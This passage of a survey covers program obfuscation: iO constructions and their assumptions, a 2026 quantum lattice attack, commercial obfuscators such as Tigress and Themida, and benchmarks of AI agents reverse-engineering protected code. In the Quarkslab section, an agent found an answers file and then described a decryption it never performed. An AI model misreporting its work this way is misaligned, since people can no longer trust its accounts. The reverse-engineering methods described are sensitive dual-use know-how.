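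Cryptographers had already used pairings on elliptic curves to build maps that allow a single multiplication, but obfuscation needs a multiplication for every matrix in the product. In 2013, Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed a map that allows many multiplications, and Jean-Sébastien Coron, Tancrède Lepoint and Mehdi Tibouchi soon proposed another. Neither group could derive the security of its map from an established problem.

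The weak point of these maps was the zero test, which returns a small number for a hidden zero and a large number for anything else. The small number depends on Doris's secret values and is too small to wrap around the modulus, so each successful test gives Axel an exact equation in those values. In 2016 Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry used such equations to attack obfuscation itself. They found pairs of equivalent programs whose obfuscations an efficient attacker can tell apart when they are built with the map of Garg, Gentry and Halevi, which iO forbids.

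These schemes were also very slow to run. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014) used Coron's map to obfuscate a program that checks a 16-bit password. On a rented 32-core server, obfuscation took about 7 hours and each evaluation about 3, and the obfuscated program filled 31 gigabytes. A plain table of the program's 65,536 answers would fit into 8 kilobytes. In *Idea: Benchmarking Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015) implemented the 2013 candidate and judged it far from practical.

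In 2017, Brent Carmer, Alex Malozemoff and Mariana Raykova obfuscated a pseudorandom function of about 62,000 gates, with a 64-bit key, in just under four hours. Evaluating it took about an hour. It seems to be the largest program that anyone has obfuscated with a general-purpose candidate and then run. However, it accepted only 12-bit inputs, so anyone could copy it with 4,096 queries.

### From functional encryption to obfuscation

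In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) cited a dozen cryptanalysis papers on earlier candidates. They proved that iO exists if four older problems are hard. Their proof follows an approach that two groups discovered at about the same time in 2015, as Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, recounts in *Obfuscation*.

The route starts from functional encryption, in which Doris can issue a key for a function $F$. Anyone who applies this key to an encryption of $x$ gets $F(x)$ and learns nothing else about $x$. To obfuscate a circuit $C$ with 64-bit inputs, Doris publishes 65 keys and one ciphertext, which contains $C$. The first key turns the ciphertext into two new ones, one containing $C$ and the bit 0, the other $C$ and the bit 1. Axel keeps the one that matches the first bit of his input, then does the same with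 the second key and the second bit, and so on. After 64 steps he holds a ciphertext that contains $C$ and his input $x$, and he applies the last key to get $C(x)$.

The function for each of the first 64 keys has to run the encryption algorithm. If encrypting took as long as computing the function, every level would be several times as large as the next, and the total would grow exponentially. The scheme therefore needs encryption to take much less computation than the function. The security proof also has to work through all $2^{64}$ inputs, so it assumes that the underlying problems resist attackers with more than polynomial time. Jain and colleagues assume subexponential hardness, meaning that for some constant $\beta>0$, which may be very small, attackers who run for $2^{k^\beta}$ steps on a problem of size $k$ still fail.

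(In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical formulas with $n$ variables. The hypothesis set the minimum at $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. Refuting it does not contradict the much weaker requirement of Jain and colleagues. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also calculated that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.)

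### Four older assumptions

Earlier work had narrowed the problem to one missing part, a way to expand a short secret seed into a longer random-looking string with polynomials of degree 2. The limit is 2 because a pairing can multiply two hidden numbers only once. Until 2020, every proposal for this part needed some newly invented assumption. Jain and colleagues managed with these four:

1. *Learning with errors (LWE).* The noisy linear equations of the earlier sections, all of them slightly wrong, are hard to solve.
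2. *Learning parity with noise (LPN), over a large field.* Here nearly all the equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. With $\ell$ unknowns, a fraction $1/\ell^\delta$ is wrong for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For a million unknowns and $\delta=2/3$, that is one equation in 10,000. Axel could solve a million correct equations easily, but the chance that a million random ones are all correct is about $4\times10^{-44}$.
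3. *A very simple pseudorandom generator.* It stretches $n$ random bits to $n^{1+\tau}$ random-looking ones, for some $\tau>0$, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, such as five.
4. *Diffie–Hellman with pairings.* The ordinary Diffie–Hellman assumption, that $g^{uv}$ looks random next to $g^u$ and $g^v$, holds in both groups that the pairing combines.

All four come from other parts of cryptography, and the work behind LPN goes back to the 1950s.

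The new idea was to use LPN to simplify the generator. Let $\sigma$ be a random seed for the generator $G$. Doris hides it by publishing a random matrix $A$ and

$$b=sA+e+\sigma,$$

where $s$ is a short secret and $e$ is zero in all but one position in 10,000. Someone who knows $s$ can subtract $sA$ and get $\sigma+e$, which is nearly always right. Each output bit of $G$ reads only five positions, so applying $G$ to $\sigma+e$ gives wrong results for at most about one output in 2,000.

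This calculation has degree 5 in $s$, which is too high for a pairing. So Doris computes all products of up to three entries of $s$ in advance and makes them part of the secret seed. Any product of five entries is then a product of two stored numbers, so the calculation has degree 2 in the stored numbers. The extra numbers take up relatively little space if $\sigma$ is much longer than $s$.

Doris still has to correct the wrong outputs. She arranges the corrections in tables, for example 100 by 100, each with about five nonzero entries. Such a table can be written as the product of a $100\times5$ matrix and a $5\times100$ matrix, so she can store 1,000 numbers instead of 10,000. Multiplying the two matrices to recover the table is also a degree-2 computation.

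A quantum computer would break this construction because the fourth assumption would fail. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm computes $u$ from $g^u$, and Axel could then compute $g^{uv}$ and check it directly. Later versions needed only three assumptions, but they still use pairings, as Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) point out in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*.

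### Ciphertexts with hints

Cryptographers who want iO that is secure against quantum computers have mostly tried to build it from LWE. They can aim for a weaker form called *exponentially efficient* iO, or xiO, which is enough to build full iO when combined with LWE. An xiO obfuscator may take as long as writing out a full table of the program's inputs and outputs, but its result has to be noticeably shorter than the table.

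In the usual design, Doris encrypts her circuit homomorphically. Axel uses the ciphertext to compute an encrypted table of outputs, and Doris publishes a short hint that lets him decrypt the table. The hint must not help him decrypt anything else. The LWE assumption doesn't cover attackers who hold such hints, so each design has needed its own assumption that the ciphertexts stay secure against them.

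One such design, by Romain Gay and Rafael Pass (2020), reveals the difference between two sets of random choices, one from a fresh encryption of zero and the other from the ciphertext that Axel has computed. The design relied on the assumption that the fresh choices would mask the others. But the choices behind a computed ciphertext also depend on how Axel does the computation, and cryptanalysts found ways to arrange it so that the difference leaks information. Hsieh and colleagues list counterexamples or attacks against this assumption and two others behind lattice-based proposals for iO.

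They also found counterexamples to private-coin evasive LWE, which cryptographers have used to obfuscate programs with random-looking outputs. In evasive LWE, Axel sees $sB+e$, where $s$ is secret and $e$ is a small error, and gets as a hint a matrix $K$ with small entries such that $BK=P$. He can multiply the two:

$$(sB+e)K=sP+eK.$$

The evasive LWE assumption is that if $sB$ and $sP$ look random once fresh errors are added to them, then they also look random to someone who holds $K$. In the private-coin version, Axel does not see the random choices that produced $P$. However, $eK$ is a combination of the old errors, not a fresh error, and Hsieh and colleagues built cases in which its structure reveals the secret. The attacks on multilinear maps also worked by studying leftover errors, and cryptographers had believed that evasive LWE was immune to those attacks.

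### The proposals of 2025

Hsieh and colleagues designed their own assumption, Circular Security with Random Opening, to avoid these failures. The public key of the homomorphic scheme is a matrix $\bar B$ that consists of a random matrix $B$ and a noisy row $rB+e$, where $r$ is the secret key. An encryption of zero is $C^*=\bar B R^*$, and the hint is $R^*$, which on its own is just a random matrix with small entries. The equation holds exactly, even for the noisy row, so when Axel multiplies $\bar B$ by the hint he gets $C^*$ with no leftover error to study. He could have computed $C^*$ without the hint, because the scheme derives it from ciphertexts he already has.

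An attack would therefore have to combine the hint and the ciphertexts in some less obvious way, and Hsieh and colleagues know of no technique that does so. However, nobody has derived the new assumption from LWE. The new assumption is falsifiable, meaning that an attacker could demonstrate a break in an efficient test. Evasive LWE is not falsifiable, because it makes a claim about every possible way of choosing $P$.

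Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) arrived at a similar principle in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, where the hints are as random as they can be while still decrypting correctly. To generate them efficiently, Doris needs matrices with a special trapdoor, whose security rests on NTRU, a problem about polynomials that dates from the 1990s. The full obfuscator also needs a new assumption, Equivocal LWE.

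In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) proved that an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions, combined with LWE, is enough to build iO for every circuit. A new method would therefore only have to supply this obfuscator. It must meet a definition they call average-case iO, and both it and LWE must have subexponential security. Earlier designs relied on homomorphic encryption, which Branco and colleagues replaced with a protocol that splits each output into two shares that add up to it. The 2014 theorem about auxiliary input does not rule out an obfuscator of this kind, because that theorem concerns the virtual black-box guarantee.

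According to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026), nobody has yet built post-quantum iO from standard assumptions or shown that the usual kinds of proof cannot achieve this.

### What it would cost to run

Buterin estimates that the running time of the schemes with the most conservative assumptions is somewhere above $\lambda^{10}$. The security parameter $\lambda$ is usually 100 or 120, and breaking the scheme should take about $2^\lambda$ steps. At $\lambda=100$, running the scheme would take more than $10^{20}$ steps, or over 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Buterin writes that an actual estimate of the running time for one of these protocols would exceed the lifetime of the universe.

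Axel spends much of the time on the tree of ciphertexts, where he has to run an encryption algorithm inside a decryption for every bit of his input. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replaced this with matrix products. Axel picks one published matrix for each input bit, based on the bit's value, and multiplies the matrices to get an encoding of his input. He then computes on the encoding to get an encrypted output, which he can decrypt only if he ran the right circuit.

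In the older method, the ratio of the time spent handling the input bits to the time spent on the final decryption grew at least as fast as $L^5$, where $L$ is the number of input bits. In Diamond iO, this ratio shrinks like $1/L^2$. Suegami and colleagues estimate that when obfuscating pseudorandom functions, Diamond iO's input step is at least $2^{118}$ (about $3\times10^{35}$) times faster than the old one. It takes less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the estimated evaluation time, and practically all the rest goes to decryption. Buterin calls the total computation "planetary", compared with "galactic" for the older schemes, but says it is still infeasible.

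The drawback is a riskier set of assumptions. Diamond iO needs LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption called all-product LWE. For general circuits, it also treats one pseudorandom function as an idealized oracle. Hsieh and colleagues constructed special cases in which private-coin evasive LWE fails, so the assumption is false as a general statement. Diamond iO could still be secure if its own matrices avoid the weakness, but its proof cannot rely on the general assumption.

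The project behind Diamond iO cannot yet obfuscate programs that take inputs of useful length. *Machina iO*, a roadmap from PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, lists obfuscation for inputs of at least 64 bits as a goal for 2026 and reports the work as 10% complete. PSE planned to use Devcon 2026, an Ethereum conference, to present either a working obfuscated program with inputs of that length or an estimate of the hardware required.

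### Local mixing

In 2024, Ran Canetti and coauthors proposed a very different approach that uses no lattices or pairings. As Buterin explains in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), Doris first rewrites her circuit using reversible gates. Each gate acts on three wires and flips the bit on the first unless the second carries a 0 and the third a 1. In Buterin's example, a circuit that adds two 2-bit numbers goes from eight ordinary gates to 16 reversible ones.

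A circuit made of reversible gates is easy to rewrite without changing what it computes. Two copies of the same gate in a row cancel out, so Doris can insert such a pair anywhere. She can also replace any short run of gates with a different run that has the same effect. She makes many random changes of this kind, hoping to remove every trace of the original design. Before she starts, she adds gates so that Axel cannot learn anything by running the circuit backward or by putting unexpected values on its helper wires.

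If mixing erased every trace of the starting circuit, two equivalent circuits of equal size would look the same afterward, as iO requires. But mixing can't make every such pair identical. If a polynomial number of small changes led from any two equivalent circuits to the same third one, the list of changes would be a short proof that the two are equivalent, and most complexity theorists doubt that such short proofs always exist. The security of local mixing therefore has to depend on Axel being unable to retrace the changes.

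*Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) describes how Canetti's framework splits the security claim into a fairly weak obfuscation property, which only has to hold for random circuits, and an assumption about pseudorandomness. Neither follows from the hardness of a standard problem. Buterin compares the approach to the design of hash functions, which people trust because decades of attacks have failed, and notes that local mixing "sits on a graveyard of failed attempts at white-box cryptography". Its designers hope to use AI to fit decades of attacks and repairs into a few years.

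### The lattice attack of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems much faster than any earlier method, at least for very large problems. It works only on structured lattices. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company found the algorithm with unreleased Claude models.

The difference between structured and unstructured lattices is easiest to see in the public matrix of an LWE problem. In the unstructured version, a $256\times256$ matrix consists of 65,536 independent random numbers. In a structured version, only the first row is random, and each further row is made by shifting the one before it and changing a sign. This reduces storage to 256 numbers and makes multiplication much faster. The new algorithm exploits this pattern, while the most practical attacks do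 not use it and work the same way on both kinds of lattice, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

The obfuscation candidates differ in which kind of lattice they use:

| Candidate | Assumptions | Lattices | Known quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and coauthors, with the first multilinear map | Security of the map | Structured | Broken without a quantum computer |
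| Jain and colleagues | LWE, LPN, simple generator, pairings | Unstructured | Shor's algorithm breaks the pairings |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Circular Security with Random Opening | Unstructured | None |
| Cini and colleagues | NTRU, Equivocal LWE | Structured in the NTRU part | Possibly the new algorithm |
| Branco and colleagues | LWE, iO for pseudorandom functions | Unstructured in the LWE part | None on LWE |
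| Diamond iO | LWE, evasive LWE, all-product LWE | Unstructured, unless an implementation uses structured versions for speed | None on the unstructured version |
| Local mixing | Two assumptions about random circuits | None | None |

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), several of whose members received the results two weeks early, described the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For matrices made of a fixed number of structured blocks of size $n$, where $n$ is a power of two, the attack takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$. The constant hidden in the exponent is large, and even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two US encryption and signature standards that CIRG examined. These standards also keep $n$ fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks, which makes the attack much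 slower.

The attack matters sooner for iO because the security proofs concern what happens as $n$ grows. With base-2 logarithms, the running time $n^{c\log n}$ equals $2^{c(\log n)^2}$, which for large $n$ is smaller than $2^{n^\beta}$ for every $\beta>0$. Any proof that assumes subexponential quantum hardness for the affected problems therefore relies on a false assumption, even if nobody could ever run the attack in practice. Whether this applies to Cini and colleagues' work depends on the polynomials and error sizes they use for NTRU. Ryan lists an NTRU-based signature standard among those whose security cryptographers should reassess.

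Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream cryptosystems with unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that those cryptosystems are secure. It is weaker evidence for the obfuscators that use them, because attacks broke the earlier hint assumptions without solving LWE, by targeting the hints or the leftover errors.

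## Commercial and open-source code obfuscators

None of the candidates in the previous section can obfuscate a program that Doris could sell. Software companies instead use tools that work on ordinary code, cause a tolerable slowdown and have no proof of security. Like local mixing, these tools make many small changes that preserve what a program computes. Their makers aim only to slow attackers down, not to meet a definition such as iO.

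*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites ProGuard as a typical tool. ProGuard renames the classes, methods and fields in Java and Android programs. Obfuscator-LLVM is an open-source extension of the LLVM compiler. Tigress, from Christian Collberg's group at the University of Arizona, rewrites C source code. VMProtect and Themida are commercial products that software vendors usually apply to the few functions they most want to protect. Malware authors also use such tools, so security companies publish much of the research on reversing the obfuscation.

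### One license check, two transformations

Suppose Doris's program accepts a serial number if dividing it by 97 leaves a remainder of 13:

```c
int licensed(int serial) {
    if (serial % 97 == 13)
        return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

The simplest transformation is renaming. The tool changes `licensed` to `a` and `serial` to `b`, so Axel can no longer find the check by searching for names like those. Compilers already drop most names from C programs, so renaming matters more in languages such as Java and JavaScript, where many names stay in the program that customers receive.

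An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome is known when the code is obfuscated, but which a reader has to work out. For example, $x(x+1)$ is even for any whole number $x$, so a test for whether it is odd always fails. An obfuscator can put such a test in front of a page of meaningless code, which readers can't safely ignore until they are convinced that the program never reaches it.

Control-flow flattening hides the order in which a program's steps run. The tool cuts the function into blocks, numbers them, and puts them in a loop that runs whichever block the variable `state` selects:

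```c
int licensed(int serial) {
    int state = 4, result = 0;
    while (state != 0) {
        switch (state) {
            case 1: result = 1; state = 0; break;
            case 4: state = (serial % 97 == 13) ? 1 : 7; break;
            case 7: result = 0; state = 0; break;
        }
    }
    return result;
}
```

The function starts at block 4, which leads to block 1 or block 7. Axel can follow three blocks at a glance. A real function may have hundreds of blocks, with state numbers in the billions that the program computes indirectly.

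Mixed boolean-arithmetic expressions replace a simple calculation with an equivalent mixture of arithmetic and operations on bits. For example,

$$x+y=(x\oplus y)+2\,(x\wedge y),$$

because $\oplus$ adds the bits without carrying and $\wedge$ finds the positions that produce a carry. Tools nest such identities until one addition fills many lines. The variables in the result may not even matter. The expression $(\lnot x\wedge 12)+(x\wedge 12)$ always equals 12, since each bit of 12 appears in exactly one of the two terms. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* (2026), a post from a company that sells code protection, describes a longer expression of this type that decoded a hidden text. It seemed to depend on a variable, but an AI agent worked out that the variable had no effect.

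The most elaborate tools translate a function into a private bytecode, a machine language that only the protected program uses, and add an interpreter for it. Programmers call this virtualization. Applied to the original license check, it gives something like this:

```c
unsigned char code[] = {58, 145, 97, 7, 13, 196};

int licensed(int serial) {
    int p = 0, a = 0;
    for (;;) switch (code[p++]) {
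        case 58:  a = serial;           break;
        case 145: a = a % code[p++];    break;
        case 7:   a = (a == code[p++]); break;
        case 196: return a;
    }
}
```

The interpreter reads the six numbers in `code` as instructions to load the serial number, take the remainder after division by 97, compare it with 13 and return the answer. Axel can see the interpreter with a standard disassembler, but the same interpreter could run many other rules. To find Doris's rule, he has to work out what 58, 145, 7 and 196 stand for and then read `code`. The tool can pick new numbers for every program, so his notes on one product won't apply to the next.

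All three versions accept 13, 110, 207 and so on. If Axel tries serial numbers in order from 0, he finds a valid one on the fourteenth try, because the function is learnable and no transformation can change that. The code around the function is also unchanged, so Axel can still delete the line that stops the program when `licensed` returns 0.

### Why the usual yardsticks are not proofs

In the late 1990s, Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low proposed four yardsticks for rating such transformations:

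- *Potency* is how much harder the code becomes for a person to read. For a program $P$ and its transformed version $P'$, it equals $E(P')/E(P)-1$, where $E$ is some measure of complexity, such as the number of lines or branches.
- *Resilience* is how hard the transformation is to undo automatically. It combines the time a programmer needs to write a deobfuscator with the time and memory the deobfuscator then needs to run.
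- *Stealth* is how well the added code blends in with the rest of the program.
- *Cost* is the extra time and memory that the transformed program uses.

If $E$ counts lines, flattening the license check gives a potency of $11/5-1=1.2$. Adding six useless lines instead would give the same score. Xu and colleagues object that research on practical obfuscation generally uses these measures, which show how much obscurity a tool has added but not how much of the program's meaning is still readable.

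Resilience ratings have a different weakness, since they depend on which attacks people have thought of. The original taxonomy gave renaming its top grade, "one-way", because it removes the original names from the program. Xu and colleagues cite a later attack that used machine learning to predict many of the original names in obfuscated Android apps from the remaining code.

A proof of virtual black-box security covers every efficient attacker, including those using methods nobody has invented yet, whereas a score on one of the four yardsticks reflects only a formula or a test against existing deobfuscators. Ajorian, Lavoie and Tschudin (2024) make a similar complaint in *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation*. They accept that practical tools work at least partly, but say the security these tools provide is unclear because nobody has properly defined the adversary.

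### Solving for the input

One of the best-studied automatic attacks is symbolic execution, which runs a program with an unknown in place of the input. For the license check, the unknown is the serial number $s$. The analysis tool records that the program returns 1 if $s \bmod 97=13$, then passes this equation to a constraint solver, which finds a serial number that works.

Virtualization adds many steps, but hardly any of them depend on $s$. The interpreter reads the same six numbers in the same order for every serial number. The tool can carry out the steps that don't depend on $s$, and it ends up with the same equation as before.

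In 2016 Sebastian Banescu, Collberg and three coauthors tested symbolic execution attacks on more than 5,000 obfuscated C programs. Many existing transformations, including virtualization, offered little protection. The transformations that stopped the attacks were new ones that subtly changed the program's behavior, which Barak and colleagues' definition of an obfuscator does not allow.

Commercial protectors are harder targets, but they have the same weakness. IDontCode and naci (2026), in *Static Devirtualization of Themida*, used symbolic evaluation to turn Themida's bytecode back into ordinary code, then cleaned up the result with compiler optimizations. They say the method works on nearly every virtualizing protector after minor modifications. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) automates an early step of such an attack.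 Its trained model labels the main parts of an interpreter with 99.8% accuracy, though an analyst still has to work out what the bytecode does.

Symbolic execution scales poorly when many branches depend on the input. Forty such branches in a row can create $2^{40}$ paths, about a trillion. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents often ran into this path explosion when they tried symbolic execution on a program with heavily transformed control flow. The agents sometimes continued with the same method anyway.

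### Experiments with people

A transformation that a solver handles easily may still slow down a person. In 2014 Mariano Ceccato and coauthors published five controlled experiments in which university students tried to understand or attack two Java programs. Renaming hindered the attackers more than opaque predicates did, although it is a much simpler technique. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (2017), students attacked C programs with and without VarMerge, which combines several variables into one. VarMerge cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time to about a sixth.

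*Manual Reverse Engineering on 20 VMP-protected functions*, an entry on the benchmark results site Wizwand, lists a January 2026 user study of commercial protectors. Participants succeeded on all of the unprotected functions, 67% of those protected with VMProtect and 58% of those protected with Themida. The entry does not include how long the successful attacks took.

The student experiments probably overstate how much obfuscation would slow a professional with good tools. Even a sixfold slowdown is small compared with the cryptographic protection described in earlier sections, where each extra bit in a random password doubles the attacker's work.

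### Language models as reverse engineers

*Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (Apvrille and Nakov, April 2025) found that AI sped up malware analysis but that an experienced analyst had to guide it constantly. By 2026 agents were doing whole analyses alone. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same two compiled programs that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study, and graded everyone on seven points of understanding. The models could read the code but not run it. Three of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3, scored within one point of the ten best people on each program. They needed about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

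Those programs were compiled without deliberate obfuscation, as a great deal of software is. Newer models are much better at reading such programs. Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026) reports that on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% with four. Anyone can set up such an agent with free software such as Reverse Engineer Anything, which connects coding agents to the standard analysis tools (InfoQ, *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis*, 2026).

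In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) tested models on programs much like Doris's license check. Each program accepts only certain passwords, serial numbers or files, and the model has five minutes to produce one. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 at an average cost of 86 cents, including a check protected by opaque predicates and another written in a tiny private bytecode. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven, but not the one with opaque predicates. Each of the 12 programs had at most 54 lines of source code. Within the time allowed, GPT-5.5 solved only three of eight puzzles that hobbyists had published.

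The most detailed test of individual transformations comes from Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026). In April 2026 researchers at this security company obfuscated a short password check with Tigress in 21 ways and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password without running the program. A second copy of the model supervised the work and stopped attempts that were going nowhere. Wherever Claude succeeded, they tried again with Tigress's most aggressive settings. Some of the results were:

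| Protection | Default settings | Most aggressive settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solved, $0.43, 2 minutes | Solved in a repeat, $0.36, 2 minutes |
| Mixed boolean-arithmetic | Solved, $0.47, 2 minutes | Solved, $0.71, 4 minutes |
| Flattening | Solved, $1.27, 7 minutes | Solved, $1.69, 10 minutes |
| Flattening and mixed boolean-arithmetic | Solved, $1.47, 8 minutes | Solved, $6.60, 35 minutes |
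| Private bytecode | Solved, $6.00, 25 minutes | Solved, $5.07, 26 minutes |
| Code generated while the program runs | Failed, $5.90, 32 minutes | Not tested |
| One bytecode interpreter inside another | Failed, about $6 | Not tested |

Claude solved 8 of the 20 versions the researchers could evaluate, counting the unprotected one, and none of the seven with the heaviest combinations. On the most aggressive settings, running Claude cost more when mixed boolean-arithmetic was combined with flattening ($6.60) than with a private bytecode ($5.96). The researchers thought this was because flattening produces one huge function, while the pieces of a bytecode interpreter stay small enough to read. They also thought Claude might have solved the harder versions with a larger budget and some guidance.

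Claude failed partly because it could not run anything. Quarkslab gave its agents that ability and asked them to recover hidden text from programs protected with flattening, opaque predicates and mixed boolean-arithmetic. The agents found the routine that decoded the text, copied it or ran it in an emulator, and read the result, all without undoing the protection. This took about 45 minutes on average. One agent found a file with the answers and then described a decryption it had never performed. Quarkslab concludes that AI has not broken obfuscation, since nothing was deobfuscated. That distinction does little to help an owner who wanted to hide a secret value. It would matter more to the traders with their algorithm, because a competitor who can run a piece of code still may not understand the method behind it.

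Obfuscation that slows people down doesn't always slow down models. Nishizaka and colleagues gave three agents 24 challenges from hacking competitions held in 2025, and each agent solved between 14 and 19. Two of them took 11 and 13 minutes to solve a challenge that only 0.7% of the human teams had solved, but all three failed a challenge that no human team had solved. Planted clues worked well against the agents. In one program, the decompiler output made it look as if a decoy function did the checking, and several agents derived a false solution from that function, which the program never runs. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) likewise found that misleading names led models to confident wrong answers, and that flattening still made code harder to understand for both people and models. Models trained to reason coped better.

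In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 88 challenges to see where such attempts fail. Failed runs usually identified the program's structure but did not work out what it did, and few of them succeeded when given more budget or reasoning effort. The delay that obfuscation adds may therefore be hard to estimate in hours. Letting a model that has failed on a program run ten times as long may change little, while the next model may succeed in minutes.

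### Whether delay is enough

Critics say these tools only delay an attacker, and the measurements support that view. In Elastic's test, a transformation stopped Claude only if it generated code at run time or was combined with others. One forum post, *Deobfuscating two JS obfuscators (VM bytecode + control-flow flattening) with Claude Code*, reports that Claude Code took about ten minutes to recover readable source from a 13-line JavaScript function that an obfuscator had expanded to 1,587 lines with nine layers of protection. Bukhteyev (2025), of the security company Check Point, reported that AI cut the analysis of XLoader, a heavily encrypted malware family, from days to hours.

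Defenders answer that they are selling delay. Quarkslab states that "obfuscation is not security" and calls it a cost multiplier. The 2001 theorem does not contradict this position, because it concerns attackers who run in polynomial time, and a thousand years of work on one particular program is still a fixed number of steps. A tool can fail the virtual black-box definition and still keep an analyst busy for a month. As Ajorian and colleagues point out, the theorem also does not rule out protecting particular practical programs. But it does not show that any particular tool works, so the defenders have to rely on measurements too.

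Thales' *The Mythos Era* reports a test of the company's own product. An AI agent found 8 of 10 planted flaws in an unprotected program in about three minutes. It worked on the protected version for nearly seven hours and found none. That is far longer than the delays in Elastic's test, but Thales chose the program, the agent and the protection, and an independent test might turn out differently.

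The value of a delay depends on how many programs the attacker has to analyze. In Elastic's test, the cost rose from 43 cents for the unprotected password check to about $6 for an unsuccessful attempt on the nested interpreters. A security company examining 100,000 malware samples would pay about $43,000 at the lower price and $600,000 at the higher one, so obfuscation could well keep it from analyzing them all. Axel has only one program to analyze and has to succeed only once. He would gladly pay $600 if the program contained the key to a film player or a license check that he could remove for everybody.

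Obfuscation that only delays an attacker can be enough if the secret soon loses its value. A game company that earns most of its revenue in the first weeks after release may be satisfied with a month's delay, but a key that protects the same films for ten years needs a much longer delay than any in these experiments.

Defenders do better when they hide dormant behaviors. Elastic's researchers hid the password check inside a modified encryption library, where only an unusual input could trigger it. When they asked Claude to analyze the program without mentioning anything hidden, it described an ordinary encryption program and stopped. When they told it to look for a hidden check, it noticed something odd but still did not find the code. The first six versions had failed this second test, and the researchers thought a skilled person would see through the final one within five minutes.

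Whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders depends on the type of obfuscation. For standard transformations, attackers have clearly gained more. AI has cut the analysis of a compiled program from about an hour of expert time to minutes, but it could save defenders little effort because running Tigress or Obfuscator-LLVM was already automatic.

AI has also reduced the expert time needed to invent a new protection. Elastic's researchers had Claude write three new obfuscation schemes designed to resist Claude itself during a one-week project, and say that a motivated person could do the same in a long weekend. One scheme wrapped a program's password check in 100,000 layers of encryption, each needing a value from the layer before. The program ran in 55 milliseconds, but Claude spent 56 minutes and $9.67 trying to decrypt it by analysis alone, and failed. The researchers expect this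 advantage to be short-lived, because an agent that can run the program has much less to do.

An attacker can also wait, because a vendor cannot strengthen copies of a protected program that it has already sold. The attacker can give the same copy to each new AI model that comes out.

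## Scrambled model weights and secure chips

The tools in the previous section give Axel every instruction of a program. A company that ships an AI model to customers' phones or laptops can hide a small part from him. Most of these devices contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, which is a region of the processor designed to keep its contents secret from the machine's owner. Doris would like to run her whole model there, but a TEE has little memory and usually cannot use the graphics chip (GPU), which is much faster at the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work. She usually compromises by scrambling the weights and leaving them in ordinary memory. The GPU computes with the scrambled weights, and the TEE keeps only the small secret needed to correct the results.

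### A two-by-two example

Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$:

$$x=(1,\,2),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad xW=(7,\,9).$$

The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The GPU receives

$$\widetilde W=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\20&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and returns $x\widetilde W=(45,\,14)$. The TEE swaps the two numbers back, divides them by 2 and 5, and gets $(7,\,9)$. In a layer with 768 rows and 768 columns, the secret is an ordering and 768 scale factors, while the matrix has 589,824 weights.

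Other schemes add a mask to the weights. A completely random mask $R$ would hide $W$ well, but to remove it the TEE would have to compute $xR$, which takes as much computation as $xW$. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical masks therefore need a structure that lets the TEE remove them with little computation. A sparse mask changes only a few entries. A low-rank mask has the form $AB$, where $A$ has only a few columns and $B$ only a few rows, so the TEE can compute $xA$ and then multiply the short result by $B$.

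Some systems save time by generating a fixed set of random noise vectors in advance and mixing them in new proportions for each request. With ten vectors, every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional space. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes how an attacker can combine many requests to solve for the secrets.

### Keeping part of a program in hardware

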